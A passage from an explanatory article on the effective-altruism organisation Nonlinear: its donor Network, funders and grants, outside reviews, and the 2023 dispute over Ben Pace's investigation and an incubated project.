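The first few extra donors help the good project a lot. After ten, more donors add little benefit, while the danger from the harmful project keeps growing. Real donors talk to each other and make similar mistakes, so both effects would be weaker. Still, the noise in donors' judgements is a better reason to combine them than to let the most enthusiastic donor decide. The Emergency Fund's group chat partly did this, because donors could warn each other.

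When Nonlinear announced the Network, a commenter objected that some of its donors might fund a dangerous project that the Long-Term Future Fund had spotted and turned down. Nonlinear replied that the donors were giving anyway and would now have better options. It added that the Long-Term Future Fund could make mistakes too, and that people on the EA Forum would harshly criticize a bad idea. Nonlinear was more worried about good applicants giving up after one refusal.

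Public criticism only works on projects the public knows about, and it may come after donors have already funded them. It is reasonable to argue that donors were giving anyway, but this weakens the claim that sharing applications multiplies donations. The reply also differed greatly from Woods's intention in 2021 to defer to worried experts, since the Network gave them no veto.

### Were good projects already getting money?

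Another commenter had repeatedly heard from big funders that everything in AI safety that should be funded already was, and that the field was short of good people. Nonlinear's own donor profile had also described money as plentiful, though FTX's collapse had since removed a large part of it. Nonlinear replied that it had seen many people fail to get grants for work it thought was good.

A third commenter explained how this could happen even when the big funders had money. They have few staff, and a small grant takes nearly as much work to check as a large one. Unusual projects are riskier for a funder with a reputation to protect. New applicants get stuck because each funder asks why the others haven't already funded them. This is a more convincing case for the Network than noise alone, since it identifies small, unusual projects run by people without connections as the ones big funders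 are likely to miss.

The shortage may have been less severe than it seemed. To encourage applicants, Nonlinear said that many funders accepted more than half of the applications they received, and gave three examples. An applicant with an independent 50% chance at each of the three would have an 88% chance of at least one acceptance. Many applicants may only have needed to try a second or third funder, and a list of funders would have helped them almost as much as a network.

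One reader also worried that sending every application to many funders would use up grantmakers' already scarce time, though private donors reading in their spare time probably added to the total supply of reviewing. Donors might also each leave a project to somebody else if they knew that dozens of others had seen it. That worry is harder to dismiss, unless donors can see what the others plan to give.

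### Trusting the intermediary

Some people liked the Network but didn't want Nonlinear to run it. A LessWrong commenter cited allegations about how Nonlinear treated staff, which Nonlinear disputed. Another was interested in applying but wanted a tool that anyone could audit, such as open-source software that kept Nonlinear from influencing who could apply to whom. Nonlinear answered that it only connected people and made no funding decisions.

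That removed the most obvious power an intermediary could abuse, but Nonlinear still held the applications, admitted the donors and offered to coordinate grants, and some donors to the Emergency Fund had asked it to decide for them. A similar question had come up over EA Houses, when Jonas Vollmer, one of Nonlinear's advisers, asked whether Nonlinear would remove hosts or guests with a record of unwanted sexual advances. Emerson Spartz said it did some light checking and would welcome warnings. In both cases Nonlinear wanted to run a simple service without much supervision, but users were relying on it to keep bad actors out.

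A platform can make some of this visible. Manifund, for instance, lists projects publicly and gives selected people money to distribute among the projects. It was still taking applications in March 2026, according to *Funding*, a directory of AI safety funders.

### What happened to the Network

Nonlinear doesn't seem to have published how much money the Network moved or how many applicants received any. A Foresight Institute summary of a talk by Woods mentions a "successful first funding round" but gives no figures. (It also calls the Network an initiative of the institute, but Nonlinear's own announcements show that Nonlinear created and ran it.)

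According to the summary, Nonlinear was planning later rounds with matching and quadratic funding. In quadratic funding, a central pot tops up donations to a project according to how many people gave as well as how much. The usual formula adds up the square roots of the contributions and squares the result. One donor's $100 produces a total of $100, but $1 each from 100 donors produces $10,000 if the pot is large enough. This would have favoured projects with broad support over those with a single enthusiastic backer and eased the problem of harmful projects.

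atury's *funding opportunity for personal professional development* reported that in March 2024 Nonlinear was inviting people in AI safety to apply through the Network for coaching, therapy, classes and software. The Support Fund had paid anyone who met its criteria, but an applicant to the Network had to interest a donor. *Funding* dates the last round to 2024 and lists both the Network and Superlinear as closed to applications.

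By 2025 Nonlinear was offering public advocacy grants to people who could raise awareness of existential risk from AI, or of futures containing suffering on a vast scale, and to people who would campaign for a pause in AI development. It preferred video makers, social-media writers and protest organisers who already had an audience and worked fast, and it ruled out slow projects. This suited Emerson Spartz's background in viral media. Views and turnout are also easier to count than the effect of a researcher's extra hours. But fast public campaigning carries the reputational risk that had worried people at the launch. One commenter feared that publicising extreme suffering could make it more likely.

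Nonlinear planned to take applications every four months, with a deadline on 25 August 2025. In March 2026, the directory listed the advocacy grants as closed, which could mean that they had ended or that Nonlinear was between rounds.

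## How did reviewers, funders and critics judge Nonlinear?

Larks, a pseudonymous analyst who had reviewed AI safety organisations every year since 2016, published the first outside review of Nonlinear on 23 December 2021, before Nonlinear had produced much. The review was a short, favourable entry in that year's guide for donors. Larks thought that helping people in EA to hire personal assistants could be a "pretty effective way of unlocking people's time", and that Nonlinear's other plans were broadly good ideas. Larks also thought the Nonlinear Library, then two months old, might make EA writing much more accessible, but could imagine the legal risk putting off a more conservative organisation.

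These were opinions about plans. Larks normally compared an organisation's output over the year, mainly research papers, with its budget. Nonlinear had one finished product to list, and its entry gives no budget. Larks did give figures for AI Safety Support, another young organisation offering services to researchers, which spent $170,000 in 2021 and planned to spend $650,000 the next year. Nonlinear published its request for someone to found the hiring agency more than three weeks after the review.

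Larks acknowledged that judging organisations by past results puts start-ups at a disadvantage, but thought this was right for donors without close connections to them. People who knew a new organisation well should provide more of its early money, and less expert donors could take over once it had results to show. On that view, Nonlinear in late 2021 was a bet for people who knew its founders. But Larks also worried that donors who bet on individuals end up overfunding good talkers and their own friends. (Larks had so many undisclosed conflicts of interest that year that readers were told to assume one for every organisation in the review.)

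Larks's general views also count against Nonlinear's 2025 advocacy grants, which paid for public campaigning. Larks thought that campaigning to the general public about AI policy probably did more harm than good, because useful policy needs agreement among AI researchers and public pressure might turn them against it. But Larks was writing almost a year before ChatGPT came out, when far fewer people had an opinion about AI.

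### Who paid for Nonlinear?

Nonlinear began with a single donor. By the end of 2022, three outside funders had given it a total of $864,000, and a fourth seems to have given $73,000 to the hiring agency Nonlinear was incubating. The largest grant came through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022), which advises Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, on his donations. Open Philanthropy made the smallest grant, as part of its work to build the community of people trying to reduce global catastrophic risks.

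| Funder | Amount | Purpose | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $599,000 | General support | First half of 2022 |
| FTX Future Fund | $250,000 | Specific work, not including emergency grants | 2022 |
| Open Philanthropy | $15,000 | Incubating the hiring agency | January 2022 |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | $73,000 | The hiring agency, paid to it directly | Probably 2022 |

The EA Forum's page about Nonlinear mentions the Future Fund's grant and cites the fund's own list. In November 2022 Nonlinear told a forum user that its emergency grants fell outside the scope of this money, so the Future Fund must have restricted how it could be spent. Nonlinear also said that Emerson Spartz was donating a six-figure sum every year. His donations let Nonlinear keep going without convincing outsiders, but they aren't an independent judgement of the work.

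Tallinn's grant was the third largest of the 32 on the fund's list, behind those to the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research and the policy organisation Alpenglow, and made up about 7% of the roughly $8.6 million total. Its size suggests strong support, though not necessarily broad agreement. Five "recommenders" estimated how much good additional money would do at each applicant, then discussed and revised their estimates. Tallinn chose how far to rely on each recommender and could adjust the final amounts. The fund designed this process to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about, and it warns that the results don't represent the group's average opinion.

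If Tallinn had relied on all five recommenders equally, each would have controlled about $1.7 million. One enthusiastic recommender could then have given Nonlinear the full $599,000 while the other four gave it nothing. Outsiders can't tell whether anything like this happened. No recommender publicly objected to the grant, although at least one did object to another grant in the same round. The Nonlinear Network later worked in a similar way, but had no one like Tallinn to make the final decision.

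A grant is evidence of what a funder expected, and these funders don't seem to have published any later assessment of the kind GiveWell wrote about Woods's previous charity. The results of general support are especially hard to check, because Nonlinear could spend it on the Library, prizes, salaries or anything else it did. Open Philanthropy's $15,000 grant is easier to check, because it was meant to help create a hiring agency, which existed for a while.

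Nonlinear doesn't appear on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's lists for the second half of 2022, either half of 2023, or 2025. The recommenders might have lost interest, but Nonlinear may not have applied, and the lists leave out some grants. The first two of these rounds came before the public dispute of September 2023, so the dispute can't fully explain Nonlinear's absence. Tallinn continued to support incubators. The lists include $30,000 for Alexandra Bos's Catalyze Impact in 2023 and $74,000 in 2025.

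### A dispute over an incubated project

On 7 September 2023, Ben Pace, who had managed a shared office for people working on existential risk, published *Sharing Information About Nonlinear*. He had spent 100 to 200 hours investigating complaints from two people who had lived and worked with Nonlinear's founders. Most of the post concerns the complainants' pay, living conditions and fear of retaliation, and Nonlinear disputes much of it. One of the two, whom Pace calls Alice, was there to start an organisation, so her case tests the incubation model.

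Pace wrote that Alice was the only person to go through Nonlinear's incubation programme. He seems not to have counted the three founders of the hiring agency, who lived elsewhere. Alice began travelling with Nonlinear in November 2021, later left her previous job, and was working on Nonlinear's projects from around February 2022. The organisation she was setting up had $100,000 from FTX, which may have been part of the Future Fund's grant.

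Alice expected the launch to give her financial independence. According to Pace, Woods told her in her last month that she would work quite independently, but that the money would stay in Nonlinear's bank account and she would have to ask for it. Alice said she quit because of this. As she left, she gave Nonlinear full ownership of the organisation, at its request.

Woods, however, told Pace that Alice had misunderstood the terms of the incubation and should have checked them with her, and that Alice had been free to set her own salary. After talking to both sides, Pace concluded that Woods had regarded Alice as an employee since the end of February, while Emerson Spartz had thought of her mainly as someone who was travelling and collaborating with them by choice. If so, Alice could have checked the terms with one founder and still been wrong about what the other believed.

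Whether the handover was fair depends on whether Alice was an employee or a founder with seed funding. An employee who builds a project for her employer normally leaves it and its budget behind when she resigns, while a funded founder expects to keep both. Nonlinear used the word "incubation" for both arrangements, so Alice could have known which one she was in only from an explicit agreement.

It was not improper for Nonlinear to hold the money for a new project, because new projects often have no legal entity and an established charity receives their grants. Nonlinear relied on the same kind of help when the Survival and Flourishing Fund listed Rethink Charity USA as the charity that would receive Nonlinear's $599,000. This arrangement works well when everyone agrees in advance who can approve spending and what happens to the remaining money if the founder leaves.

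Incubation is much riskier when funders also have other kinds of power over the founder. Woods and Emerson Spartz were Alice's mentors, and at least one of them considered herself Alice's manager. They all lived together, and Pace reported that Spartz personally paid Alice's living costs. A founder can usually ignore a mentor's bad advice, but falling out with Woods and Spartz would have put Alice's income, home and project at risk.

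The mentors had a conflict of interest as well. When they advised Alice on how independent her organisation should be, they were also deciding how much control Nonlinear would give up. That would have been a problem even if they meant well. Charity Science's early help for Fortify Health had involved much less, so after a quarrel the founder would have lost an adviser but not a place to live. Woods told Pace in March 2023 that she had decided not to live with employees in future.

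Pace advised anyone who worked with Nonlinear's founders to sign a legal employment contract, keep written records of all financial agreements and have a salary paid into their own bank account. He also thought it quite plausible (above 20%) that Nonlinear would spend a grant on something other than what it had told the funder. He gave this as an impression and cited no example of a misspent grant, so the claim deserves much less weight than his account of Alice's project.

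### How reliable was the investigation?

Pace warned readers at the start that much of his information came from searching for negative information about the founders, and asked them to allow for this. He had spoken to 10 to 15 people who had dealt with Nonlinear. Before publishing, he talked to the founders for about three hours and wrote a summary of their replies, which Emerson Spartz called a "good summary".

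Emerson Spartz later complained that readers were mistaking that summary for Nonlinear's whole response, when it was "just the tip of the iceberg". He said Nonlinear disputed at least 85 of the post's claims and would answer them point by point. Woods published the long reply, *Nonlinear's Evidence*, on 12 December 2023. Pace responded that he was investigating the two or three claims in it that most contradicted his post and intended to publish what he found.

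A week after the reply, a forum user called TracingWoodgrains published *Effective Aspersions*, a critique of how Pace had investigated Nonlinear. During this debate, one forum user wrote that they had previously seen Pace's decisions to look for negative information and not to delay publication as simple mistakes, but now thought both were egregious. They also doubted that a warning at the top of a post could correct for the way it presented its evidence. They found Nonlinear's rebuttals compelling, but thought both sides had presented their evidence in a biased way.

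Forum readers didn't clearly take one side. The page on Nonlinear lists Pace's post with 432 points, Woods's reply with 151 and the critique of Pace with 346. Many readers evidently thought the complaints deserved attention, and many thought Pace had handled them badly, though points measure approval rather than accuracy.

A former colleague also defended Woods in a comment on *Announcing Nonlinear Emergency Funding* (Woods, 2022), calling her "a good and ethical leader". The commenter had worked closely with her at Charity Science Health for about a year in 2018 and 2019, later led that organization, and had since become a good friend of hers. Their experience of working with her is relevant to her character, but it predates Nonlinear.

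The objections to Pace's method matter most for claims about the founders' character and how they treated people day to day, because a different choice of witnesses could give a very different picture. They matter less for the incubation terms, because Woods herself described a misunderstanding about them, and Pace's account of how Woods and Spartz each saw Alice's role came partly from Nonlinear. Who was to blame is harder to say, but a written agreement would have protected Nonlinear too, since Nonlinear could have pointed to the terms if Alice had got them wrong.

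### The contract for the hiring agency

The hiring agency did have such an agreement, because one of its funders insisted on it. After Pace's post appeared, a forum user was shocked to find the EA Infrastructure Fund's $73,000 grant listed in the fund's database under Nonlinear's name. The fund, which supports projects that help the EA community, replied that the entry was misleading. It said it had paid the agency, a separate company, and that none of the money had gone through Nonlinear.

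The community health team, which deals with concerns about people's behaviour in EA, had known about the application. One member had already heard some of the complaints that Pace later published, but decided not to advise the fund to reject the application. The three people who would run the agency were not Nonlinear staff, and the team member had no concerns about them. They also weren't going to live with Woods and Spartz, which lowered the risk to them.

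Because the complaints were confidential, the team member couldn't look for more information, or share details with the fund that might identify a complainant or let Nonlinear guess that a complaint had influenced the decision. The team member could still ask for a condition, and the fund required the agency and Nonlinear to sign an incubation contract that set out their roles, their responsibilities and who would make decisions. The contract was meant to prevent the two sides from having different expectations about who owned the project and who could use its money, which was one of the problems Alice had reported.

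The fund said it would very probably not have asked for a contract without this advice. In 2023, both the fund and the team member thought the grant had been reasonable.

The team member hadn't asked for the grant to be paid directly to the agency, but was pleased that it was. Direct payment was at least as useful as the contract. A contract sets out what each side is entitled to, but if they fall out, the side holding the money can wait while the other runs short. The agency's founders had the grant in their own company and lived in their own homes, so they could accept Nonlinear's mentoring without depending on Nonlinear for everything else.

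The agency still seems to have faded away, but there is no public sign that its founders and Nonlinear fought over it. One case can't prove that the contract prevented a dispute. The precaution was also taken only because somebody had complained and the complaint had reached the right person. If Nonlinear had used a standard contract for everyone it incubated, Alice could have read the terms before she left her job.

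### Has anyone measured Nonlinear's impact?

Nobody seems to have published an independent evaluation of how much good Nonlinear did. Larks came closest, but wrote too early to have results to assess. Pace wasn't trying to weigh Nonlinear's overall benefits and harms, and the argument over his post was about conduct, which is a separate question from how useful Nonlinear's projects were.

Nonlinear is also hard to evaluate because there seem to be no public totals for the hiring agency's placements or the Network's grants. Even with those totals, an evaluator estimating counterfactual impact would have to ask employers and donors what they would have done otherwise, which gets harder every year as they forget their alternatives.
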